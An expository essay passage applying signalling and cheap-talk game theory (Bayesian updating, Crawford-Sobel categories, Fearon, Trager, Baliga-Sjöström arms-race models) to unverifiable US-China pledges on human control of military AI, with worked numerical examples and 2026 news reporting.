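# When costless state pledges carry information: cheap talk, audience costs and tying hands

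## What a pledge must do to inform a rival

A restraint pledge is a state's declaration, outside any treaty and without verification, that it will not do something it could do. Such a pledge is easy to make, and a government that means to break it can use the same words. Economists and political scientists have therefore asked when, if ever, a rival should change its mind after hearing one. Their main tool is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

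Suppose State A declares that humans will decide every major military action involving AI. Its rival, State B, is considering whether to hand some of its own launch decisions to machines because it fears that A's machines will outpace B's officers. A has signed nothing, and B has no inspectors in A's command posts. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary claimed that Presidents Trump and Xi had reached a similar understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current name for AI).

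B cannot see what kind of state A is. Game theorists call this a player's type, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) defines as a variable that summarises private information. Here, A's type is how much it would gain by letting machines decide after promising not to. Two types are enough for most purposes: a sincere A, which would gain little from breaking its promise and will keep it, and an insincere A, which will break its promise as soon as it benefits from doing so. Real governments fall somewhere along a range, and some may not know their own type until they are at war and tempted to break the promise.

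A signal is any word or act from which B might infer A's type. Cheap talk is a costless message that binds nobody and that B cannot check when A sends it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if they fail to make good on it. One such loss is an audience cost, which a leader suffers when people who heard a commitment see the leader break it. This can be lost support at home (a domestic audience cost) or lost credibility or cooperation abroad (an international reputation cost).

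Nobody can tell from the wording of A's declaration whether it is cheap talk or a costly signal. CSET counts unilateral AI policy statements among the ways a state can tie its hands, which means creating a cost that it will incur only if it breaks the commitment. The declaration is a costly signal if any voter, ally or court would punish a breach, and cheap talk if none would. Calling a pledge "costless" means only that it costs nothing to make, and whether it would also cost nothing to break has to be settled by evidence.

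### How far a pledge should move belief

A pledge is informative when it changes a rational rival's estimate of the pledger's type or future conduct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability B gave to A's being sincere before A spoke, s the share of sincere states that would make the pledge, and q the share of insincere states that would make it. After the pledge, B's estimate should be:

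p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × q)

Say that B starts with even odds and that sincere states always pledge. It helps to picture a hundred possible versions of A, fifty of each type. If all fifty insincere ones pledge as well, B hears a hundred identical declarations, half of them honest, and its estimate stays at 50%. If only 60% of the insincere ones pledge, there are eighty declarations, fifty of them honest, and the estimate rises to 62.5%. If 20% do, fifty of sixty are honest and the estimate reaches 83%. A more suspicious rival moves too, from a lower start:

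| Insincere states that pledge | Belief after the pledge, starting from 50% | Belief after the pledge, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 29% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The words of the pledge appear nowhere in this calculation. Everything depends on what keeps some insincere states from speaking.

A costless pledge carries some information if something makes even a minority of malign states hold back from making it. Such pledges are usually dismissed on the grounds, set out by Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments read their adversaries, that benign and malign states alike could perform a costless act, so the act carries no credible information. But Bayes' rule depends on how often malign states do perform the act, so the sceptic also has to show that nothing makes them hold back.

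Often nothing stops insincere states from pledging. When 60% of them pledge, the other twenty of the imagined hundred states stay silent. Since every sincere state pledges, B can be certain that a silent A is insincere. An insincere A that foresees this has a good reason to pledge. As more insincere states do so, B's estimate of the chance that a pledging A is sincere falls back towards 50%. Types pool when they all send the same message and separate when they send different ones. In the least informative outcome, called a babbling equilibrium, messages are unrelated to type and the rival is right to ignore them.

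An informative pledge may still leave B's conduct unchanged. Suppose B will keep its own launch decisions under human control only if it is at least 70% sure that A is sincere. A rise from 50% to 62.5% then will not change what B does. Starting from even odds, if every sincere state pledges, B would respond only when fewer than about 43% of insincere states pledge too. A pledge can also lower B's confidence that A is sincere. A state with no interest in autonomous weapons may see no reason to talk about them, while a state that is building them has good reason to sound reassuring. If 40% of sincere states pledge and 80% of insincere ones do, B's confidence should fall from 50% to 33%.

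A costly pledge informs a rival only if the cost weighs more heavily on a state that intends to cheat than on a sincere one. If both types would accept the cost equally readily, the rival cannot tell them apart. A penalty for breach weighs more on the cheat almost by definition, since a sincere state does not expect to incur it. A state can instead incur a cost at once, whatever it does later, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls sinking costs and contrasts with tying hands.

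### Informing and binding

A pledge can inform a rival or constrain the state that makes it, and it can do either without the other.

Suppose A's generals distrust automated targeting, so A would keep humans in charge whatever it had promised, and its government announces this policy in a speech. Suppose too that governments whose generals want automation tend to avoid such speeches, because a public promise would start a quarrel with their own officers. B can then infer from the speech that A's generals probably don't want automation. But nothing binds A to the policy. A new chief of staff could persuade the government to automate targeting next year, and it could drop the policy without penalty.

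Now suppose A's leader privately promises the ruling party's inner circle that no machine will ever order a strike, and his colleagues would remove him for breaking that promise. The promise binds him tightly, but B learns nothing from it because B never hears of it.

When B can see what binds A, the binding helps B in two ways. It discourages some insincere states from pledging, and it gives those that pledge anyway a reason to comply. But if the penalty for breaking a pledge is so heavy that even an insincere A would keep its word, insincere states can pledge as safely as sincere ones. Although B then learns nothing about A's type, it can rely on A's conduct, which may be all it wanted to know.

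The idea that a state might want to be bound goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example was the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because the other party would have no protection. Schelling therefore treats the right to be sued as the power to make a promise. A cannot offer B a court that would enforce its pledge, so it needs some other penalty that it would suffer if it cheated.

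### Why assurances are harder to test than threats

Much of the theory of signalling between states concerns threats, but a restraint pledge is an assurance, a promise not to harm or exploit another state. Slantchev (2014), in a lecture on credible commitments, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if he complies with them. A's declaration fits this definition of a promise only loosely, since A has asked for nothing in return. In practice, threats and assurances go together. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies.

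A rival can test a threat by defying it. If A has threatened to retaliate when B's troops cross a river, and they cross, then B, A's voters and A's allies can all see whether A retaliates. B has no comparable way to test A's promise about AI. A would break that promise inside its own command posts, perhaps by changing a software setting, and B might find out years later, in a war, or never. Schelling described the general difficulty: "Fulfillment is not always observable." His example was a man who sells his vote in a secret election, where the buyer cannot check how he voted.

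A state could also breach its pledge without meaning to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds still formally counts as the human who decided, so B would struggle to call this a violation even if it could watch the officer at work.

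Schelling also pointed out that a state has to pay for a promise that works, but pays for a threat only if the threat does not work. A never has to carry out a threat that works, but it must keep a successful restraint pledge for as long as B relies on it, and the temptation to break the pledge may grow as the technology improves. So even a pledge that was sincere when A made it is weaker evidence about A's behaviour ten years later.

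These differences limit how far research on threats applies to pledges of restraint. Voters can see when a leader fails to carry out a threat, and may well punish the leader for it. They cannot punish a secret breach of a restraint pledge, so an insincere government that expects secrecy will discount the penalty accordingly. Misplaced trust in a pledge can also be more dangerous, because B may leave itself open to attack if it believes an empty assurance, whereas believing an empty threat leads it to give up something it could have kept.

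### Schelling's remedies and Jervis's indices

Schelling held that an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves any incentive to cheat, and that a convincing promise is hard to make. Even if a kidnapper wants to free his captive, and the captive would gladly swear never to inform on him, they may find no way to make the oath believable.

Some of Schelling's remedies remove the need for trust. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it unusable for military purposes. Other remedies replace a condition that can't be observed with one that can. A man who buys votes can pay if his candidate wins, however each person voted. Similarly, A might promise to keep a certain number of officers on duty at each launch site, which satellites or spies could perhaps confirm, instead of making a promise about who "decides". The substitute has to be definite. In 1950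 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which aided Europe's recovery, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling judged the scheme implausible. The word "major" in A's declaration is also indefinite, since A decides which military actions are major.

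He also proposed cutting a large promise into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Both may hold back for fear of being cheated. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one payment, and the prospect of future dealings outweighs the gain from cheating today. Instalments build trust because each donor can see whether the other has paid. They help A and B less, because B cannot see whether A's officers are still deciding.

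Ten years later the political scientist Robert Jervis turned from how a state makes its promises credible to how an observer should interpret them. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) he combined Schelling's work on bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people manage the impressions they give. The book's central distinction, according to Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000), is between signals and indices. Signals are statements of intention that an actor can issue "on the cheap". Indices are evidence about an actor's likely behaviour that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of the actor to be faked. A's declaration is a signal, while decades of training its whole officer corps to distrust automation would be closer to an index.

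Snyder says that scholars now commonly call signals and indices "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The newer terms obscure the fact that an index can be informative even if it costs its owner nothing, because the other type has no means of producing it. This is closer to what Sobel calls a verifiable information game, in which each type has a signal that only that type can send. The distinction matters for AI pledges because a search limited to costly gestures would miss revealing facts about a state that nobody intended as a message.

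Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices, and much of his later work concerned how leaders misread one another. Yarhi-Milo continues this line of work. In her "selective attention" thesis, she argues that individual biases, along with the interests and habits of organisations, shape which indicators an observer treats as credible, so a country's political leaders and intelligence services may draw different conclusions about the same adversary. Bayes' rule describes what B ought to infer from A's declaration, but researchers need experiments and archives to learn what B's president and analysts actually infer.

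Several things might deter an insincere A from making a pledge, or make it keep one. The two states' interests may overlap enough that A gains little by misleading B. A may want B and other observers to believe its future pledges. Its citizens or foreign partners may punish a breach. A legislature may turn the pledge into domestic law, so that an official who ignores it risks a court case. Or A may have professed a principle so often that critics can shame it for acting otherwise, a pressure that scholars call rhetorical entrapment. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship, and because both sides know this, even a "costless" threat conveys information. This argument applies less well to pledges of restraint, because a threat puts the relationship at risk immediately, while a reassurance does so only if B later discovers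 that it was false.

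## Models of cheap talk with partly shared interests

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published *Strategic Information Transmission*, whose model of cheap talk became the standard one. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act. They prefer somewhat different actions, and the sender's bias, b, measures how far apart those actions are. Trager (2010) sums up the result in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, writing that communication can be more precise when the players' interests are more closely aligned.

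The model fits a restraint pledge if restraint comes in degrees. Suppose State A knows how far it will hold back on military AI, a level t between 0 (not at all) and 1 (completely). State B cannot see t and thinks every value equally likely. B then chooses its own level of restraint, a, and would like to match A's. If B holds back less than A, it spends money on an arms race it did not need, and if it holds back more, it falls behind. A would like B to go a little further than A does, to t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between B's restraint and the level that side wants, so B loses (a − t)² and A loses (a − t − b)². Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and it is simple enough to solve by hand.

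### Why exact claims fail and vague ones survive

If the bias b is 0.05, the two states want nearly the same thing. If B took exact figures at face value, an A that planned to hold back by 0.40 would announce 0.45, because it wants B to hold back by 0.45. Expecting this, B would subtract 0.05, and A would then add more. However small the bias, B cannot take an exact figure at face value, because there is always a slightly less restrained A that would want to make the same claim.

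Now suppose A says only that it will hold back "a little", "somewhat" or "a great deal". B takes "a little" to mean anything up to 0.13, "somewhat" to mean 0.13 to 0.47, and "a great deal" to mean anything higher. B responds with the middle of each range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An A at 0.40 still wants B at 0.45, but it can no longer get there by exaggerating slightly. A truthfully says "somewhat" because B's response of 0.30 is only 0.15 too low, while the response to "a great deal" would be 0.28 too high.

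One condition fixes the boundaries. An A that sits exactly on the line between two categories must be indifferent between them, so the response it wants, which lies b above the line, has to be halfway between B's two responses. If the categories run from w to x and from x to y, B's responses are (w + x)/2 and (x + y)/2, and setting their midpoint equal to x + b gives:

y − x = (x − w) + 4b

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider when b is 0.05. At most three categories then fit on the scale, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, because with four the increases alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) would add up to more than the scale's length of 1. At b = 1/4, a second category would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so only babbling is possible.

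| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries between them | B's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of B's average squared error.)

The categories are narrow for states with little restraint and wide for states with a lot. If A admits that it will hold back very little, B can believe it and estimate A's restraint fairly precisely, because no state in the model gains by seeming less restrained than it is. A promise to hold back a great deal could come from any state with restraint above 0.47. At b = 0.20, nine in ten states make the stronger of the two possible statements, so hearing it should raise B's estimate of A's restraint only from 0.50 to 0.55.

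A may still use exact words, such as announcing that humans will make every targeting decision. B need not ignore the announcement, but it should read it as a claim that A belongs somewhere in the top category. The precise wording adds nothing B can use, because the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model never gets to check the claim. Schelling wanted promises to be definite, but he was thinking of promises whose breach somebody could later detect and punish.

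The model also does not guarantee that A and B will use even three categories. Babbling remains possible however small b is, and a code with two categories, divided at 0.40, is also stable when b is 0.05. Before A learned its own t, both states would prefer the code with three categories, since it gives each the smallest average loss. But they need a common understanding of what the words mean, which two governments with little history of frank talk may lack.

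### Why rivals misrepresent

James Fearon was more pessimistic about rivals in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, both sides would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. They can fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) restates the argument with a model of two states that dispute a divisible good, such as territory.

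In a simple example, two states dispute a territory worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. Whoever wins, the state that holds the territory would lose 0.10 from the fighting. The claimant would lose 0.02 if it is resolute and 0.20 if it is irresolute, so it would accept no share below 0.48 in the first case and no share below 0.30 in the second. The holder does not know which type it faces. If it offers 0.48, it avoids war for certain and keeps 0.52. If it offers 0.30, it keeps 0.70 when the claimant is irresolute, but a resolute claimant goes to war, which leaves the holder with 0.40 on average. The low offer gives the holder more on average whenever it puts the chance of a resolute claimant below 60%.

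An irresolute claimant therefore gains 0.18 if it can convince the holder that it is resolute, so it will say whatever a resolute claimant would say. The holder learns nothing from these statements and makes the low offer. A resolute claimant then goes to war over a difference that the two could have settled.

Talk fails here because both kinds of claimant want the same response, the largest possible offer. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a state at 0.10 wants B at 0.15 and a state at 0.80 wants B at 0.85, so they gain from sending different messages. States in a crisis have a motive to look tougher than they are, and states making restraint pledges have a motive to look more harmless, but in both cases costless talk can carry information only if different types of state want different responses. A government that planned to automate its forces as soon as B relaxed would want B to hold back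 completely. If a sincere government wanted that too, B could not tell from any costless statement which of them it faced. A sceptic about restraint pledges implicitly assumes that every A wants as much restraint from B as it can get. That is plausible for weapons but less so for B's safety testing, which A might not want B to give up at all.

### Two issues at once

Trager starts from the same pessimistic conclusion about a single issue and shows that adding a second issue can overturn it. In his model, one state threatens another over two issues, and only the threatening state knows which of them it would fight for. In his worked example, each state values peace on its own terms at 50 and war at 20. Losing an issue lowers the value of peace by 5 for a state that cares little about it. For a state that cares a lot, the loss lowers it by 35 if the state is the threatener and by 15 if it is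 the target. Each state has a 60% chance of caring a lot about any given issue. The threatener will fight rather than lose an issue it cares a lot about, because peace without that issue would be worth at most 15. It will give up the others without fighting.

In the informative outcome, a threatener that cares about only one issue says which, and the target concedes that issue and keeps the other. A threatener that cares about both issues or neither claims to care about both. The target responds to that claim by conceding both issues 64% of the time and nothing the rest of the time.

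A threatener that cares only about the first issue does better to be honest. If it admits this, it gets that issue and loses the other, an outcome worth 45. If it claims to care about both, it has a 64% chance of an outcome worth 50 and a 36% chance of a war worth 20, or 39.2 on average. When the threatener names only the first issue, the target's belief that it will fight over that issue rises from 60% to certainty. A claim that both issues matter is weaker evidence, because states that care about neither also make it as a bluff. Even so, in Trager's calculation, the target's estimate that only a double concession will prevent war rises from 36% to 69%.

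Trager's example is the 1961 Vienna summit, where President Kennedy told the Soviet leader Khrushchev that they were "not now talking about Laos". By conceding that Laos mattered less, Kennedy made his stand on Berlin more believable. The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown in 2007 that cheap talk over several dimensions can convey information where talk over one could not, though their version of Crawford and Sobel's model does not include war. Trager reports that Levy and Razin found limits on what talk over several dimensions can convey, and that Morrow argued that a state which tries to link issues may look weak.

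A restraint pledge could have this structure. Suppose A promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch but says openly that it will not make the same promise about drones. Whether admitting this makes the promise more credible depends on how B responds. If B gives A more of what A says it values, A has reason to rank its priorities truthfully. But if B uses the ranking to decide which of A's programmes to guard against, an A that intends to cheat will misstate its ranking so that B guards against the wrong one.

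A conversation can also convey more information than a one-sided declaration. Trager cites Aumann and Hart's result that some information comes out only during discussion, after the other side has revealed something of its own. He also cites Krishna and Morgan, who found that communication can improve when the receiver takes an active part, even though the receiver's messages are costless too.

In Trager's example, the threatener stays honest because the larger claim brings a risk of war. The same risk could keep a threatener honest on a single issue if a tougher claim brought both a better offer and a greater danger of fighting. Suppose the earlier claimants, for whom war is worth 0.48 and 0.30, can secure 0.50 with modest language, while tough language secures 0.60 half the time and leads to war the other half. Tough language is then worth 0.54 to the resolute claimant and 0.45 to the irresolute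 one, so only the resolute claimant prefers it. Trager credits a number of theorists, including Kristopher Ramsay, with helping to explain how costless private diplomacy can convey information.

A government that falsely reassures a rival risks immediate harm from the danger itself only if that danger threatens both states. For example, a government that falsely tells its rival that a runaway AI system is under control may delay the response that would have protected its own networks. How much information a pledge can carry therefore depends on what the pledge is about.

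### Where American and Chinese interests meet

On 10 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about China to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he described a new dialogue between the two countries on super intelligence. He said they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

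Bessent's speech was cheap talk, and he had to please American listeners as well as Chinese ones. The speech is weak evidence of what either government wants unless that government's conduct matches it. Still, subjects can be roughly ranked by how much a state would gain by misleading the other about them.

The first case is warnings about runaway agents, meaning AI systems that act outside their developers' control. An agent that spreads through computer networks could harm either country, and a state has little to gain by inventing an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had already agreed to a channel in September. Some bias remains, because a government that reports an accident reveals what its systems can do and how badly it guards them, so it will tend to understate the accident. If so, the model predicts that B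 can believe an admission of a grave incident almost fully, while reports of a "minor" one will cover a wide range of severity. A channel with three levels of severity might therefore work, even though one that depended on exact damage reports would not.

Testing practice ranks close behind. Each country benefits if the other catches a dangerous model before releasing it, and B can try out a testing method that A describes, so B would soon find out if it were useless. A's reports of its own test results are less credible, because A would like B to think its models are safe. A shared method may also help a rival build better systems.

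Countries have partly shared interests in human control of nuclear use. Neither gains from a nuclear war that a machine starts by mistake, but each may gain from having its forces seen as more cautious than they are or, when it wants to deter an attack, its retaliation seen as more certain than it is. Neither government's account of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November singled out nuclear weapons. Bessent said they had agreed that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The content common to both accounts is about as coarse as the model would predict.

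Interests diverge over the pace of development, because each country gains if only the other slows down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. Two days later Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Wu and Cao (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, reported for Xinhua that Guo was answering a question about calls by Amodei and other executives to slow frontier AI, and that he said spreading threat narratives served nobody's interest. He criticised the case for a slowdown and did not offer one, though his published remarks do not rule one out.

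Trump was blunter. He called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported, and in Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposed anything "to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Both governments thus passed up a promise that would have required no sacrifice to make. Perhaps they expected someone to hold them to it, or thought the other side would not believe it. If both would rather slow down together than race, they face a stag hunt, in which the fear of slowing down alone matters more than the temptation to cheat.

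The two countries' interests overlap least on military advantage, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Here their conduct matches their words. In September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November, just after visiting Shenzhen, he said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reports that quarrels over chips and export controls had continued through the summit. On this subject b is surely large, so a bare promise by either country not to seek an advantage should not change the other's beliefs.

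### When rivals dispute how much they share

Crawford and Sobel assume that both players know b, the gap between their interests. Washington and Beijing disagree about the size of that gap, even for subjects near the top of the order. Amodei presented a slowdown as protection against a danger to everyone. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". It also reports that he expected the export controls he proposed to widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which gave the charge some basis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree safety is needed but differ over how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He argued that measures with a sound security rationale turn into competition policy once they are judged by whether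 they slow China down.

In the earlier example, suppose B suspects that A is an exploiter, which wants B to hold back as far as possible whatever A does itself. B thinks this is as likely as A being sincere with a bias of only 1/20. An exploiter always says that it will hold back "a great deal", so B's best response to that pledge falls from 0.73 to 0.57, not far above the 0.50 it would choose if A had said nothing. Because B now responds less to the strongest pledge, sincere states with only moderate restraint can make it without leading B to hold back more than they want. The lowest level of restraint at which they make it drops from 0.47 to 0.33. Milder statements remain believable, since an exploiter never makes them. The suspicion hurts A when it is sincere and highly restrained, because it has no stronger statement available.

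Even this calculation requires A to know how suspicious B is. Governments that misjudge each other's suspicions may also misjudge what their words convey, and if A thinks its good intentions are obvious, it will tend to expect too much from a speech. Sun advised beginning with limited risks that neither country wants and that both can verify. The two governments should agree about b more easily on such risks, and to the extent that B can check A's statements, those statements are no longer cheap talk.

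## Models of talk before an arms race

In Crawford and Sobel's model one state talks and the other acts. In an arms race both states talk and both act, and each has to decide whether to arm before it can see what the other has done. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model this choice with three numbers. New weapons cost a state c. If it arms alone, it also gains μ (the Greek letter mu) from its lead. If it refrains while its rival arms, it loses d. State A's payoffs are then:

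| | B arms | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −c | μ − c |
| A refrains | −d | 0 |

Take μ = 1, c = 2 and d = 5. A likes it best when neither state arms, but if B is going to arm, A would rather arm too and lose 2 than fall behind and lose 5. If B has the same preferences, the two are in a stag hunt. Let p be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will arm. Arming gives A (1 − p)μ − c on average and refraining gives it −pd, so A arms when:

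c < (1 − p)μ + pd

With these numbers the condition is 2 < 1 + 4p, so A arms if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to arm. At 20%, A expects to lose 1.2 by arming and 1.0 by refraining. At 30%, it expects to lose 1.3 by arming and 1.5 by refraining. A promise of restraint from B changes A's decision only if it lowers A's estimate from above 25% to below it.

### Aumann's objection

Two such states might agree to refrain, and neither would want to break the agreement if it expected the other to keep it. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). Suppose A has already decided to arm. If B refrains, A gets −1 instead of −2, so A has a reason to promise restraint. If A has instead decided to refrain, it gains even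 more from B's restraint, so it makes the same promise.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) distinguishes self-committing messages from self-signalling ones, which helps show what the objection proves. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A's promise is self-committing because, if B believes it and refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −1 by arming. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A's promise is not self-signalling, because A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true.

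Aumann shows that B cannot infer from A's promise that A means to keep it, but he does not show that A will break it. If both states expect promises to hold, both do best by keeping them, but the payoffs alone do not create that expectation. A may have promised in good faith and still arm if it thinks the chance that B disbelieved it and armed is more than a quarter.

The objection also depends on μ. If an armed A gained nothing from B's restraint, it would have no reason to lie. If μ is larger than c, A does better by arming, whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and a promise of restraint is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. According to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic for the stag hunt but suspected that talk would work there anyway. Laboratory experiments have since tested both views.

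### How a small fear spreads

In the example so far, each state knows the other's payoffs. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. This cost includes anything that makes a government reluctant to arm, such as other uses for the money. A committed armer is a state whose cost is below μ, so it will arm whatever its rival does.

Suppose that a state gains only 0.1 by arming alone, that it still loses 5 by falling behind, and that the cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 4. Only 2.5% of states are then committed armers. But a state with a cost of 0.2 has to allow for the chance that the other state is one of them, and by the formula above it will arm as well. So will every other state with a cost below about 0.22, which raises the share that arms to 5.6%. States with costs up to 0.37 then have reason to arm too, which raises the share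 to 9%. The next three rounds raise it to 14%, 20% and 26%, and after eleven rounds in all, every state arms. Yet in 95% of pairs neither state is a committed armer, so both would have refrained if each had been sure that the other would.

Schelling had illustrated the same spiral with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to.

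The spiral continues until both states arm only if each is unsure of the other's costs and that uncertainty is wide. If states with low costs are rare enough, a more reluctant state can ignore them, and the fear stops spreading. Baliga and Sjöström show that if everyone knows one side's true cost, and committed armers are rare, the two states can usually avoid a race. A government that made its own reluctance clear might therefore calm its rival without learning anything about the rival.

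### Which states say what

Suppose both states can now announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before they decide whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under the conditions that produce the spiral, an arrangement in which reluctant states say "Dove" and tough ones say "Hawk" still always ends in a race. A state that admitted to being tough would alarm its rival into arming, so tough states would rather say "Dove" too.

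They found a less obvious arrangement that works. In the example above, where arming alone gains 0.1, their equations divide states as follows:

| Type | Cost of arming | Share of states | Says | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 0.71 | 18% | "Dove" | arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.71 to 1.12 | 10% | "Hawk" | refrains if the rival also said "Hawk", otherwise arms |
| Normal | above 1.12 | 72% | "Dove" | refrains if the rival also said "Dove", otherwise arms |

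A very tough state will arm anyway, so it mainly wants its rival not to arm. Saying "Dove" gives it a 72% chance of that, compared with only 10% for "Hawk". A normal state with a cost of 2 loses 1.09 on average if it says "Dove" and 1.80 if it says "Hawk", because saying "Hawk" would lead to far more arms races.

The arrangement depends on the fairly tough states. They don't much mind arming, but they would prefer not to if their rival refrains, so they highly value knowing what the rival will do. If they say "Hawk", they always know, because two states that both say "Hawk" both refrain, and if only one says it, both arm. On average, a state whose cost of arming is 0.9 loses 0.81 this way. It would lose 0.83 if it said "Dove" and armed, and 0.98 if it said "Dove" and trusted a rival that also said "Dove".

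When B hears "Dove", its estimate of the chance that A is a normal state rises from 72% to only 80%. After two "Doves", each state puts the chance that the other is very tough and will arm at 20%. That is low enough for normal states not to arm, because even the least reluctant of them can tolerate a chance of up to 21%. Fairly tough states would have armed at 20% and frightened the next least reluctant states into arming too, but they have already identified themselves. Their absence leaves a gap in the range of costs among the states that said "Dove", so the fear does not spread to normal states.

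The toughest states lie, and normal states know that some states claiming to be "Doves" are lying. A normal state that meets a very tough one loses the full 5, but it accepts this risk because a race is otherwise certain. Baliga and Sjöström add that no design can remove the risk, since a state committed to arming will never agree to reveal itself. Aumann is therefore still right that the promise of restraint isn't self-signalling, but his conclusion that talk conveys no information does not follow once costs are private, because some states care more about knowing what their rival will do than about lulling it.

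Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race can be brought as close to zero as one likes by making μ, and with it the share of committed armers, small enough. In the example it falls rather slowly:

| Gain from arming alone (μ) | Committed armers | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 79% | 15% | 6% |

Without talk, both states always arm in both rows. Once μ passes about 0.30, which makes nearly 8% of states committed armers, no division of this kind exists, and talk cannot persuade a rival not to arm.

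Baliga and Sjöström read Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" before the First World War as a sincere "Dove" that Germany answered with "Hawk". They read the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, as an insincere "Dove" from Hitler. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it, much as a fairly tough state might. These cases show that governments have used all three strategies, but they do not test the theory, because Baliga and Sjöström sorted the leaders into types after the results were known.

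The arrangement also requires the two governments to share a code in which two threats bring peace and one threat brings a race, and few foreign ministries would read a threat that way. Babbling remains possible, as does a second informative outcome in which both states refrain from arming only about half the time, even when committed armers are very rare. In a later survey, *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström concede that talk cannot bring peace if every state that wants security would also lose little by attacking. They relate this limit to a model by Acharya and Ramsay that gave negative results about cheap talk.

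### A third party who wants a race

Talk can also start an arms race that would not otherwise have happened. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add a third player, an extremist in or close to country A, who wants A to arm and B to refrain. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. The extremist can only make public statements, but knows how reluctant A's leader is to arm. B does not know this.

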